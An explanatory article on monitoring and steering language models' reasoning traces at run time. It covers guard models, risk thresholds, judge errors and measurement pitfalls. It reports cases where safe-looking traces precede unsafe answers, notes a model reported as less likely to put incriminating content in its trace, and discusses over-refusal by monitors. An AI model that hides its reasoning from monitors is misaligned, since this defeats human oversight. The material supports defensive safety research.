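# Monitoring and controlling a language model's reasoning while it runs: methods, and whether they reduce harmful outputs

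## How a system can watch and change reasoning before the answer appears

Runtime monitoring of reasoning is a group of AI safety methods that act on a language model while it is still working on a reply. A second program reads the unfinished reasoning, estimates how likely it is to lead to a harmful output, and stops or redirects it if the estimate is too high. Researchers who test these methods usually report that a smaller share of dangerous requests leads to harmful outputs. It is often unclear how much of that drop the monitor caused, largely because of how these systems work.

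A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on all the text so far. A reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, in which it works through the request. It then writes the answer for the user. Each piece of the trace, *z₁, z₂, …*, depends on the request *x* and all the earlier pieces, and the answer *y* depends on *x* and the whole trace. A system can therefore intervene by changing the trace partway through, which can change everything the model writes afterwards, including the answer.

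### The control loop

Nearly all of these systems run some version of the same loop:

1. Read the trace as it stands.
2. Compute a risk score, a number that estimates how likely the output is to be harmful.
3. Compare the score with a threshold, the level at which the system acts.
4. If the score is below the threshold, let the model continue and go back to step 1. Otherwise, intervene.

A system can intervene bluntly, by ending generation and returning a refusal, or it can add a sentence to the trace, change the model's internal state, or ask the model to criticise its own draft. In each case, it must decide based on incomplete reasoning. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) identifies this as the main difficulty, since the system must evaluate a partial line of thought quickly and act without disrupting the rest of it.

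*SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear example of such a system. The reasoning model pauses after every 256 tokens of its trace, or at the next line break after that. A fast second model receives the task, the trace so far and a one-sentence description of a behaviour, and returns the probability that the description fits. The controller accumulates these probabilities, so an isolated high value fades while a run of them builds up. At the first sign of the behaviour, the system inserts a reminder into the trace. If the behaviour persists and the accumulated evidence reaches a threshold, the system ends the reasoning and steers the answer. Qian and colleagues tested this on needless re-checking and on unanswerable questions, but not on harmful requests, so their results are not evidence about safety. They suggest that the same kind of description could cover a trace that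 starts to comply with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model produce what its training taught it to refuse.

Consider two requests going through the loop, with a threshold of 0.5 and invented scores. A programmer asks how to kill a process that has frozen. At the first pause the trace has only restated the question, and the word "kill" pushes the score to 0.20. By the second pause the trace is plainly about operating systems and the score is 0.03. The answer arrives as it would have without a monitor, perhaps slightly later. (With a threshold of 0.15, the system would have stepped in on a perfectly ordinary question.)

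Someone else asks how to get a prohibited item past airport security. At the first pause, the trace contains a remark that this may be illegal, and the score is 0.35, so the model continues. By the second pause, the model has started listing methods and the score is 0.80, so the system inserts a sentence that turns the reasoning towards safety. The next score is 0.10, and the model refuses.

The model may have refused even without the monitor. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing safety classifiers, includes an almost identical case in which a model described concealment methods in its trace and then refused in its answer, with nobody intervening. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) shows a trace that clearly states the task is illegal, followed by an answer that gives harmful instructions anyway. An alarming trace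 is therefore weak evidence that the intervention prevented a harmful answer. Measuring the intervention's effect requires knowing what the model would have done without it.

### Other places to put a safeguard

Safety training happens before a user sends a request. Developers adjust the model itself so that it refuses harmful requests, and nothing extra has to run while it responds.

A system can screen the prompt at run time, before the model starts reasoning. It usually does this with a guard model, a separate model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Wu and colleagues tested 18 guard models and found that 14 did best on prompts, while reasoning traces were the hardest text overall. The weakness of prompt screening is that the guard model has to judge a request without any information about what the main model will do with it.

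A filter on the finished answer can check the whole text, but it acts late. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes this approach as the norm among mainstream open guard models. If the answer was streamed, the user may have read harmful text before the filter checks it. If the system held the answer back and the filter rejects it, the system has used computation on text that nobody will see.

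*SentGuard* (2026) argues that judging every token produces unstable decisions and frequent false alarms, especially on long reasoning, where evidence of harm builds up slowly. Its system checks whole sentences instead. The guard model in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) forecasts how harmful the likely continuations are, whereas an ordinary classifier detects a violation only after it appears in the text.

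Companies combine these layers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes safety-trained models, scans of prompts and outputs, and, for the two larger models in the family, classifiers that read the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes at each token) during generation. When those classifiers flag something, the system pauses the stream to the user while a separate check reviews the content, then either blocks the reply or resumes it. OpenAI kept this design for its next flagship, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It also trains the model's refusals on biology separately from the classifiers, so that the layers are less likely to fail on the same cases. Combining layers is sensible engineering, but it makes it hard to tell which layer produced a given refusal.

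### Four rates

Suppose a tester runs a monitored model on 200 harmful prompts and 800 harmless ones, with these invented results:

| Prompts | Total | Monitor raised a flag | Output was harmful | Model refused or spoiled the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 200 | 150 | 30 | not counted |
| Harmless | 800 | 40 | 0 | 24 |

The attack success rate is the share of harmful or jailbreak prompts that yield an output judged harmful, here 30/200, or 15%. The judge can be a person or another model. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 150/200, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 40/800, or 5%. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that are refused or whose answers are spoiled, here 24/800, or 3%. Much of the literature uses other names. For example, Wu and colleagues call the false alarm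 rate the false positive rate in their benchmark, and their false negative rate is one minus the detection rate.

None of these rates can substitute for another. The monitor missed 50 harmful prompts but only 30 outputs were harmful, so the model produced a safe output without intervention in at least 20 cases. At least 16 of the 40 false alarms also did no damage, which can happen when the intervention is a mild reminder that the model ignores.

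The counts also don't show the monitor's effect, which can only be measured by a second run with the monitor off. Suppose that run produces 80 harmful outputs. The attack success rate then fell from 40% to 15%, a difference of 50 prompts, while the monitor flagged 150. At least 70 of those flags were on prompts where the unmonitored model had produced nothing harmful. Comparing the two runs also shows where the monitor causes errors. Qian and colleagues count the tasks that a model gets right on its own but wrong with the monitor, including false refusals.

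A detection rate means little without a false alarm rate, since a monitor that flags everything scores 100%. For the biology monitor on GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported detection rates of 87.7% on prompts, 89.7% on generated text and 94.8% overall on deliberately difficult cases, but no false alarm rate. False alarms matter more in use than in a test set because real harm is rare. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, would break its harassment policy. Per 100,000 turns, a monitor with the rates in the table would catch six or seven of those violations and raise about 5,000 false alarms.

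A low false alarm rate per check can also add up to a high rate per request. One of the models that Qian and colleagues tested wrote about 16,700 tokens on average for competition mathematics problems. At the spacing they used, the monitor would pause to check roughly 50 times in a response of that length. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless requests of that length would set off the monitor at least once.

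### Why reasoning models prompted this work

Much of the interest in these methods comes from evidence that training a model to reason can weaken its refusals. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a runtime defence called SafeThink, reports results on Hades, a benchmark of harmful instructions on subjects such as violence, financial crime and self-harm. Each instruction is paired with an image designed to make a harmful reply more likely. The attack success rate was 19.13% for Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles images and text, and 69.07% for R1-Onevision, a version of the same model with added reasoning training.

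Ghosal and colleagues drew three responses to each prompt and counted the attack as a success if any one of them was harmful. The share of individual responses that were harmful must therefore be between 23% and 69% for R1-Onevision and, under the same rule, between about 6% and 19% for Qwen2.5-VL. These ranges do not overlap, so the three-response rule cannot account for the whole gap between the models. They also counted a response as harmful if either its trace or its answer was harmful. The original model writes no trace, so some of the 50-point increase may come from harmful text in the reasoning model's traces. Separate counts for traces and answers would show how much.

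*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test. The researchers further trained two small Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 reasoning examples (mathematics, code and general problems) that contained nothing harmful. On 300 harmful prompts, the rate of harmful responses rose from 10.00% to 20.33% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13.33% to 25.33% in the 7-billion-parameter model. They failed to reproduce the effect in a Gemma model, a Ministral model, two runs of a larger Qwen2.5 model, or the 3-billion-parameter model with a different mathematics dataset. These failures are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because the researchers defined the effect as a loss of safety while reasoning ability holds up. In some of the other runs reasoning ability fell, so those runs could not meet the definition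 even if safety fell too.

Other evidence is similarly uneven. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports that reasoning models generally do poorly on safety tests, but that Phi-4 reasoning models do considerably worse than Qwen's. Chan and colleagues point to a plausible reason for the variation. Developers of open reasoning models often start with a safety-trained model, train it further on science and mathematics, and release it without another round of safety training. Private companies typically add that round, which would fit with OpenAI's statement that reasoning helps its own models follow safety policies and resist attempts to get around them. Reasoning training seems to make some open models less safe, but this looks avoidable in principle, so the Hades result is a poor guide to how it will affect another model.

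One reason to intervene at run time, even if more safety training can repair the damage, is that the information a monitor needs seems to survive further training. In Zhu and colleagues' further-trained models, a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) still separated harmful from harmless requests with about 98% accuracy, even though the models complied with more of the harmful ones than before. The information also appears early. Chan and colleagues found that a probe applied after 20 sentences of reasoning could predict whether an answer written up to 50 sentences later would be safe.

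### What a builder has to decide

Anyone who wants to use that early warning must first decide whether to look for harm in the trace, the answer or both. Whether the airport example counts as harmful depends on that choice.

The system can compute the risk score from the model's reasoning text or from its activations. Text is easiest to inspect, but OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its reasoning trace better than GPT-5.6 Sol could and is less likely to put incriminating information there. Using activations avoids some of this problem but requires access to the model's internals. The builder then sets the risk threshold and the stop conditions (the rules that end generation), which determine how many harmless requests are affected for each harmful one caught.

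The system can then intervene by inserting text into the trace, editing the activations, or using a fixed budget of tokens or model calls for self-critique and outside checks. Each of these interventions changes more than one thing at once. If a system inserts a safety reminder when the monitor's score is high, the reminder might have worked just as well on every request without the monitor. A system that asks for a critique also uses more computation, which might have helped if used some other way. The builder therefore has to choose comparisons that separate these effects, in addition to testing with the whole system turned off. After release, the builder also has to choose what to measure and publish, on traffic that nobody has labelled in advance.

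## Deciding what counts as harm: the reasoning, the answer or both

An intervention can reduce unsafe reasoning traces far more than unsafe answers, so the size of a reported reduction depends on which text the researchers counted. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested an activation-editing method on MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, a small open reasoning model. On 2,000 test prompts, the method cut unsafe traces from 237 to 54 (77%) and unsafe answers from 212 to 161 (24%).

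### Four combinations of trace and answer

Li and colleagues sort responses by whether the reasoning trace and the answer are each safe. They call an unsafe trace followed by a safe answer a leak, and a safe trace followed by an unsafe answer an escape.

| Trace | Answer | Name | Who sees harmful text if the trace is hidden | Who sees it if the trace is visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Safe | Nobody | Nobody |
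| Unsafe | Safe | Leak | Anyone who can read the logs, and any tool that receives the trace | The user as well |
| Safe | Unsafe | Escape | The user | The user |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | The user, in the answer | The user, in both parts |

If a developer hides the trace and nothing else reads it, stopping leaks prevents no harm, so the developer should count only unsafe answers. If users can read the trace, a refusal at the end comes too late, and it makes more sense to count a response as harmful if either the trace or the answer is, as Ghosal and colleagues did. Publishing all four counts would let readers apply the rule that fits their own system.

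The four counts can also show whether an intervention makes the trace a worse guide to whether the answer is safe. After the edits to MiMo's activations, 161 answers were unsafe but only 54 traces were, so at least 107 unsafe answers followed a trace that looked safe. In the main evaluation of the unedited model, escapes made up 0.36% of responses, which would be about seven in 2,000. The edits seem to have made the reasoning text look safer without changing many of the answers. A monitor that reads the trace's text would probably work less well on the edited model.

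### How often the trace and the answer disagree

That main evaluation covered 15 reasoning models and about 41,000 prompts per model, from seven public collections of harmful requests, jailbreaks and real conversations. Two judge models scored every trace and answer from 1 (no meaningful concern) to 5 (severe) on 20 principles, such as privacy, child safety and legal compliance. Under the principle on physical harm, a detailed description of a harmful act scores 3 and step-by-step instructions score 4. A model can therefore discuss a dangerous request at some length in its trace before the trace counts as unsafe.

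Li and colleagues average the two judges' scores on each principle, then summarise the 20 results in two ways. If *sₖ* is the score on principle *k*, the mean severity *H* and maximum severity *M* of a trace or answer are:

*H* = (*s₁* + *s₂* + … + *s₂₀*) / 20

*M* = max(*s₁*, *s₂*, …, *s₂₀*)

A trace or answer counts as unsafe if *M* is at least 4. The mean is a poor measure of serious harm, because most harmful text breaks only a few principles. Text that scores 5 on one principle and 1 on the other 19 has a mean severity of 1.2. Mean severity was higher in the traces than in the answers for all 15 models, but by at most 0.028 points (for Gemini Pro 3.1). Averaging over all 20 principles helps explain why these differences look so small.

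The maximum gives a more mixed picture, as these five models show:

| Model | Leaks | Escapes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 3.05% | 0.63% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.57% | 1.69% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 0.49% | 0.20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.02% | 0.03% |

Those rows include the highest and lowest rates of each kind. Six of the 15 models had more escapes than leaks, so the higher average severity of traces doesn't mean that checking the trace is enough.

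These percentages are shares of all prompts, including the many that produced nothing unsafe. In a separate sample of 2,000 prompts from the same sources, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote 354 unsafe traces, or 17.7%. Its leak rate in the main evaluation was 0.84%. If the two sets are comparable, only about one in 20 of its unsafe traces ended in a safe answer. That is a much closer link between unsafe reasoning and unsafe answers than the airport example suggests, but the estimate covers only finished traces that met a strict standard for harm, from a model that is poor at refusing harmful requests.

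### Model size and reasoning

*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 reasoning models on 1,128 harmful queries. It used GPT-4o to divide each trace into short segments and label what each one does, such as inferring the user's intent, noting a broken rule or giving harmful content. The benchmark combines ten measures of the trace and answer into a safety score out of 100.

In the DeepSeek-R1 series, the score rises from 33.75 at 1.5 billion parameters to 51.42 at 671 billion. In the Qwen3 series, it rises from 37.08 at 0.6 billion parameters to 76.41 at 30 billion, then drops to 54.02 at 235 billion. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to an "always-help" tendency, in which very large models treat harmful requests as if they had a legitimate purpose. One model is weak evidence that size generally has this effect, especially since the largest DeepSeek model is nearly three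 times as big and is the safest in its series. Differences in training could also explain the drop.

A better-controlled comparison uses the Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be turned off. Reasoning made the smallest and largest models' answers riskier and the mid-sized models' answers safer. For the largest model, turning reasoning off might provide some of the benefit that researchers would otherwise credit to a monitor.

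The overall score is hard to use for judging a monitor. One of its ten measures, with a weight of one twelfth, increases with response and sentence length, so a wordier refusal counts as safer. The separate measures are more informative. Models with more harmful content in their traces also tended to give riskier answers, with a rank correlation of about 0.92. But this correlation compares different models, whereas a monitor has to distinguish safe from unsafe responses by a single model.

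### Harmful content and faulty reasoning

Some monitors look for reasoning that has gone wrong, whether or not its content is harmful. *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines safe reasoning as reasoning that understands the task, draws valid inferences and makes progress without looping or drifting. In one of its examples, someone sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the model adds 48 and 24 to get 62. The definition counts this mistake as unsafe, though it would hurt nobody. It does not cover logical reasoning that leads to harmful instructions, which is left to other safeguards.

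Their monitor found the first faulty step with 92% accuracy. This is useful for catching errors and stopping attacks that derail a model's reasoning, but it isn't evidence that the monitor would reduce harmful outputs. Faulty reasoning and harmful outputs do overlap. Misinformation had the highest severity scores of any principle in Li and colleagues' evaluation, and a bad inference about a medicine could be both illogical and dangerous. When a paper reports one combined "unsafe" rate, readers can't tell which kind of failure its monitor reduced.

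### How judge errors change both rates

Even with a clear definition of harm, a judge has to apply it to thousands of outputs, and the judge is usually another model. Suppose that it catches a share *d* of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones. If the true rate of harm is *r*, then on average, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement*:

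reported rate = *d* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with the majority label of three human annotators on 596 outputs. The table applies the error rates implied by those results to the hypothetical monitor from the previous section, which cut the true rate of harmful outputs from 40% to 15%.

| Judge | Harmful outputs caught | Harmless outputs flagged | Reported rate before | Reported rate after | Relative fall |
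|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 100% | 0% | 40.0% | 15.0% | 62.5% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 16.0% | 48.5% | 28.2% | 42% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 12.6% | 33.5% | 20.4% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 0.9% | 7.5% | 3.4% | 55% |

All three real judges understate this fall. Because the HarmBench classifier flags some harmless outputs, the reported rate would still be 16% if the monitor had eliminated harm completely. Qwen2.5-7B misses so many harmful outputs that a system with a true rate of 15% appears to have a rate of 3.4%. If two papers used different judges, the difference between their "after" rates may therefore be due more to the judges than to the monitors.

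If the judge's error rates are the same in both runs, the reported difference in percentage points is the true difference multiplied by *d* − *f*. That factor is never more than 1, so the judge can't exaggerate the improvement. The bigger danger is that the intervention changes the error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a judge that is 80% accurate on each of two systems, both of which produce harmful outputs 50% of the time. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each, it labels 60% of the first system's outputs harmful and 46% of the second's. If the first were the model without a monitor and the second the same model with one, a paper would report a 14-point improvement when there was none.

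This could easily happen with runtime interventions, which add warnings, cut text short or make it incoherent. In a small test on 20 prompts, Li and colleagues found that repeating their edits over the first eight generated tokens cut one model's unsafe rate from 80% to 15%, compared with 40% under their usual setting. But the repeated edits produced repetitive or off-topic text, which the judge may have rated as safe because it contained nothing usable, so they rejected that setting. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) tells its judge to count incoherent answers as safe. That is a reasonable way to measure harm, as long as the tester also counts incoherent replies to harmless requests as spoiled.

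With enough human labels, a researcher can correct the reported rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard formula that reverses the calculation above:

true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

For the HarmBench classifier, this turns 28.2% back into 15%. The researcher has to estimate *d* and *f* from outputs that people have labelled. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labels were enough for a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points.

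Gao recommends a simpler correction, which is to multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision (the share of its flags that are right). Precision was 0.835 for the HarmBench classifier. In the example, this estimates the "before" rate well, at 40.5%, but puts the "after" rate at 23.5% instead of 15%. Precision falls as harm becomes rarer, so it isn't safe to correct one run with a precision figure from the other.

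Even the better formula can fail if the researcher uses the same error rates for both systems. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case in which a shared correction led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. The test used exam questions, but the same problem would arise in safety tests, so people should label some outputs from both the monitored and unmonitored runs.

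### Using one classifier as both monitor and judge

The most misleading way to grade the results is to use the classifier that controlled the intervention. Suppose a model produces 80 harmful outputs on 200 prompts. The classifier flags half of them and 5% of the 120 harmless outputs, which makes 46 in total and a measured rate of 23%. The system replaces those 46 outputs with refusals. When the same classifier grades the new set, it flags nothing, so the measured rate falls to 0%. But 40 harmful outputs remain, and the true rate has only fallen from 40% to 20%.

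A monitor that checks unfinished reasoning wouldn't usually reduce measured harm to exactly zero, since the model keeps writing after each check. The final count is still biased downward, because it omits any kind of harm that the monitor overlooks.

Using a different classifier as the judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four safety judges with human labels. On outputs that three of the judges all got wrong, the fourth judge's accuracy was as low as 17%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

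Chouldechova and colleagues provide some evidence on the size of the problem. Their tests sampled many responses to each prompt and kept the one that scored as most harmful. The attack success rate was only modestly higher when the final judge picked that response than when a separate scorer did. But the scorer had the same kind of training as the judge, on similar data, so it may have shared many of the same errors.

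### How well judges agree with people

Raw agreement can be misleading when harm is rare. If 5% of outputs are harmful, a judge that labels everything safe agrees with people 95% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two model judges agreed on 95.2% of labels for harmful compliance, but their kappa was only 0.67. One of them agreed more closely with a human annotator, with a kappa of 0.86 on 185 responses.

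Most other results are lower. On 80 samples, Li and colleagues found an average kappa between judges and people of 0.71 for traces and 0.74 for answers. Their human annotators agreed with one another slightly less, at 0.62 and 0.68, so part of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the task. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports 0.64 for GPT-4o on 3,000 sampled outputs, mostly in South Asian languages.

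Agreement also depends on the type of harm. For replies to people seeking mental health support, *MHSafeEval* (2026) found raw agreement of 78% to 87% between a model judge and experts, but a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only 0.33 to 0.39. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were poor at spotting unsafe financial advice but better with explicit harms such as violence. So a judge's good score on violent requests is little reason to trust it on advice.

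Schwinn and colleagues found the worst performance, with automated judges scoring close to chance on jailbreak outputs. They collected human labels for 6,642 outputs, all of which another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the easy refusals, so their accuracy figures are probably lower than they would be on an ordinary test set. Still, people considered only 1,437 of the flagged outputs (22%) harmful, and many published attack success rates rely on this kind of flag.

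False flags also build up when a test gives the model several chances to fail. Ghosal and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of three responses was flagged. Under that rule, a judge that wrongly flags 16% of harmless responses would count about 41% of prompts with three harmless responses as successful attacks, assuming independent errors.

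## Scoring risk from the text of the reasoning

A text monitor gives a guard model the user's request *x* and the text so far, *w₁, …, wₜ*. The guard's estimate of the probability of harm is the risk score:

risk score after *t* tokens = P(unsafe | *x*, *w₁*, …, *wₜ*)

The guard reads only text, so it works even on a model whose activations the builder can't access. Researchers call a guard that scores text during generation a streaming guard model. The builder's main choice is how much new text the guard waits for before each score.

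### Tokens, sentences or steps

A guard that scores every token can act soonest, but it often has to score a word before the text that makes its purpose clear has been generated. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes guards that stop at the word "overdose" in a text about preventing overdoses. A guard that scores sentences acts slightly later but has a complete thought to score. One that scores whole reasoning steps can also check whether each step follows from the last, as the monitor for faulty reasoning by Wang, Zhou and colleagues does.

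*SentGuard* estimates the delay from these checks by simulating responses of 160 tokens on average, split into 16 chunks of about ten tokens. Each call to the guard took 36 milliseconds, so a single check at the end added 36 ms, and pausing the main model for all 16 checks added 576 ms. SentGuard checks each chunk while the main model writes the next one, and shows the user only the chunks that have passed. At speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, the main model needs at least 62.5 ms to write a chunk, so only the last check adds any delay. At 320 tokens a second, the guard falls slightly behind, and the total delay is 102.5 ms.

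Overlapping the checks hides the delay but doesn't reduce the computation. If the guard rereads the response from the start at each check, it processes 1,360 tokens to monitor a 160-token response. With the same spacing, it would process about 14 million tokens for each of the 16,700-token mathematics responses mentioned earlier. A guard can avoid most of this repeated work by storing its earlier computation. *PGuard* (2026) avoids repeated calls to a separate model by building the guard onto the main model.

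Timing matters less if the trace is hidden from the user. The guard can then run several sentences behind the model, as long as it catches up before the model shows an answer or uses a tool.

### Why classifiers trained on whole texts do worse on fragments

Most guard models learn from complete texts with one label each. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) tested how well such classifiers judge fragments. It trained Qwen2.5 models to classify whole responses, then had them judge the text after every token. It compared them with its Streaming Content Monitor, which was trained to judge fragments.

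The table gives macro F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines precision with the detection rate, and macro F1 averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses.

| Size of Qwen2.5 model | Trained and tested on whole responses | Trained on whole responses, tested on fragments | Streaming Content Monitor, tested on fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
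| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

The largest classifier still caught 98.4% of harmful responses when judging fragments, but its false alarm rate rose from about 7% to 37%. One likely reason is that it had not been trained on incomplete text. It could also raise a false alarm at every token instead of once per response. The test partly allowed for this by stopping a response only after a set number of flagged tokens, between one and ten. The Streaming Content Monitor did well under the same rule, so the lack of training on incomplete text is probably the bigger problem.

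The monitor was trained on FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompt-response pairs in which each response and each token is labelled. Labelling every token by hand would be expensive, so the researchers used a rule of thumb based on parts of speech, which makes the token labels approximate. Training also penalised the monitor when its token scores contradicted its classification of the whole response. The monitor processed 18% of a harmful response on average before stopping it, and detected over 80% of harmful responses within the first 30% of their tokens. The responses were all answers, so the results don't show how well the monitor would work on reasoning traces.

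A similar gap appears on text that includes reasoning. The test set of StreamSafe, a dataset built for *SentGuard*, consists of responses with both reasoning and an answer. Qwen3Guard-8B and LlamaGuard3-8B, two guards that normally judge complete text, had F1 scores of 95.3 and 91.8 on the full responses. When they judged the same responses sentence by sentence, they flagged 45% and 59% of the safe ones at some point.

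Training SentGuard on partial responses as well as full ones increased the share of unsafe StreamSafe responses it caught within two sentences from 67% to 90%. But the comparison doesn't include the false alarm rate of the version trained only on full responses, so some of the improvement could come from flagging all responses more readily, including safe ones.

### Three designs from 2026

Training a monitor to judge fragments is easier if the developer knows where the harm begins, but a label on a whole response doesn't show this. Zhang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *ADTGuard*, start with whole-response labels and gradually refine them into training targets for each token. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, use no token labels. They argue that a guard trained on whole texts must already build up evidence of harm as it processes them, so a monitor only has to extract that evidence.

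To do this, they use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They record each feature's peak activity in safe and unsafe samples, and score feature *j* by how well it separates them:

*sⱼ* = (mean peak in unsafe samples − mean peak in safe samples) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

NExT-Guard typically keeps the 32 features with the highest scores. The risk score at each token is the sum of these features' activations at that token, each weighted by *sⱼ*. The activations come from the guard model, so the method still needs only text from the main model.

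Fang and colleagues tested the timing of stops on 300 responses in which the unsafe passages were easy to locate. People marked the unsafe tokens, and the first marked token counted as the onset of harm. NExT-Guard's stopping points had a similar distribution to the human-marked onsets, while Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to stop earlier. This makes the Streaming Content Monitor's 18% figure less impressive, because some of those stops may have come before any harmful text appeared.

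Stopping a harmful response too early does no damage in itself, but it suggests that the guard is reacting to alarming words or to the request. Harmless conversations can also contain alarming words or requests, so the guard might stop those too. The timing test compares overall distributions, so NExT-Guard could still stop some responses early and others late.

When classifying answers, NExT-Guard had an average F1 of 84.3, compared with 77.0 for the best rival streaming guard. That lead came only from SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and the rival scored 63.7. On the other two datasets combined, the rival was slightly better. The rivals' SafeRLHF scores also look oddly low. Fang and colleagues report 63.2 for Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, whereas *SentGuard* reports 93.2 for Qwen3Guard-8B on a dataset of the same name. The two tests may have used different samples or rules for what counts as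 unsafe.

SentGuard's main advantage is speed. Across five test sets, it caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and flagged 7.4% of safe responses at some point. It read 5% to 27% of an unsafe response on average before stopping, depending on the test set, which saved 64 to 451 tokens. On StreamSafe, it read 9% and saved 164 tokens.

Stopping early probably saves less compute than the guard uses. If one response in 1,000 were unsafe, saving 451 tokens on each unsafe response would save less than half a token per response on average, and the guard would still run many times on every safe response. Keeping harmful text from the user is a better reason to stop early.

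On Safe-RLHF, SentGuard flagged 96% of unsafe responses after reading the whole request but only the first sentence of each response. A guard that read only the request might have done nearly as well. Running SentGuard on the requests alone would show how much it gained from reading the responses.

*FreoStream* tries to reduce false alarms by anticipating what comes next. When its token-level guard flags something, a second version of the guard predicts a summary of the coming text, reasons about the whole, and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the response only if both versions consider it unsafe. The researchers also retrained the token-level guard to recognise jailbreaks better. They tested each part by removing it, with GPT-4o as the protected model:

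| Version | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original token-level guard | 17.2% | 28.4% |
| Full FreoStream | 12.5% | 7.2% |
| Without the prediction step | 12.0% | 28.7% |
| Without the retraining | 17.1% | 7.1% |

The prediction step accounts for essentially all of the drop in over-refusal, and the retraining accounts for the drop in successful attacks. The prediction step is a second check that can only cancel a block, so it can't stop any additional attacks. The test doesn't show whether predicting the future text helped, because removing the prediction step also removes the second check. A second check of the existing text might have cancelled just as many false alarms.

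### Evidence on reasoning traces

Much of this evidence concerns answers, which are an imperfect guide to how a guard will do on a trace:

| System or benchmark | What it scores | Text used in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | Tokens | Answers |
| NExT-Guard | Tokens | Prompts and answers |
| SentGuard | Sentences | Answers in four test sets, reasoning and answers together in StreamSafe |
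| FreoStream | Tokens, then predicted text | Responses from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 |
| HarmThoughts | Sentences | Reasoning traces |
| AURA | Reasoning steps | Short step-by-step responses written on request |

Wu and colleagues note that developers train most guard models on prompts and answers. Reasoning traces are different because they mix safe and unsafe material and often mention harmful subjects for harmless reasons. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which established guards lost up to 20 F1 points when applied to traces.

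HarmThoughts contains 56,931 sentences from 1,018 traces by four open reasoning models. Each sentence has one of 16 labels for what it does in the reasoning. Ten labels describe harmful behaviours, such as giving reasons to abandon a refusal, assuming the user has good intentions in order to comply, or breaking a harmful task into steps. Three describe behaviour that preserves safety, and three are neutral. About 69% of the sentences have a harmful label. Human annotators labelled 691 sentences from 13 traces, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used examples from these to label the full set.

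Existing models did poorly at assigning the 16 labels. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a few worked examples, had a macro F1 of 0.56 out of 1, and GPT-4o scored 0.41. A Llama model with only 3 billion parameters reached 0.64 after training on HarmThoughts, though some of that gain may come from learning Claude's labelling habits. Gemini 2.0 Flash, when given worked examples, failed to return a usable label for 34% of sentences. Kakkar and colleagues say such failures often happened because a model refused to process harmful text, which would be a serious flaw in a monitor.

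A monitor that only decides whether to step in may not need 16 labels. When Kakkar and colleagues merged the labels into two, harmful and safe, the scores of detectors that read activations rose from roughly 0.25–0.50 to 0.70–0.85 or better. They didn't report the same comparison for the models that read text. Every trace in the dataset is at least partly harmful, so these scores don't measure how often a detector would interrupt an ordinary request.

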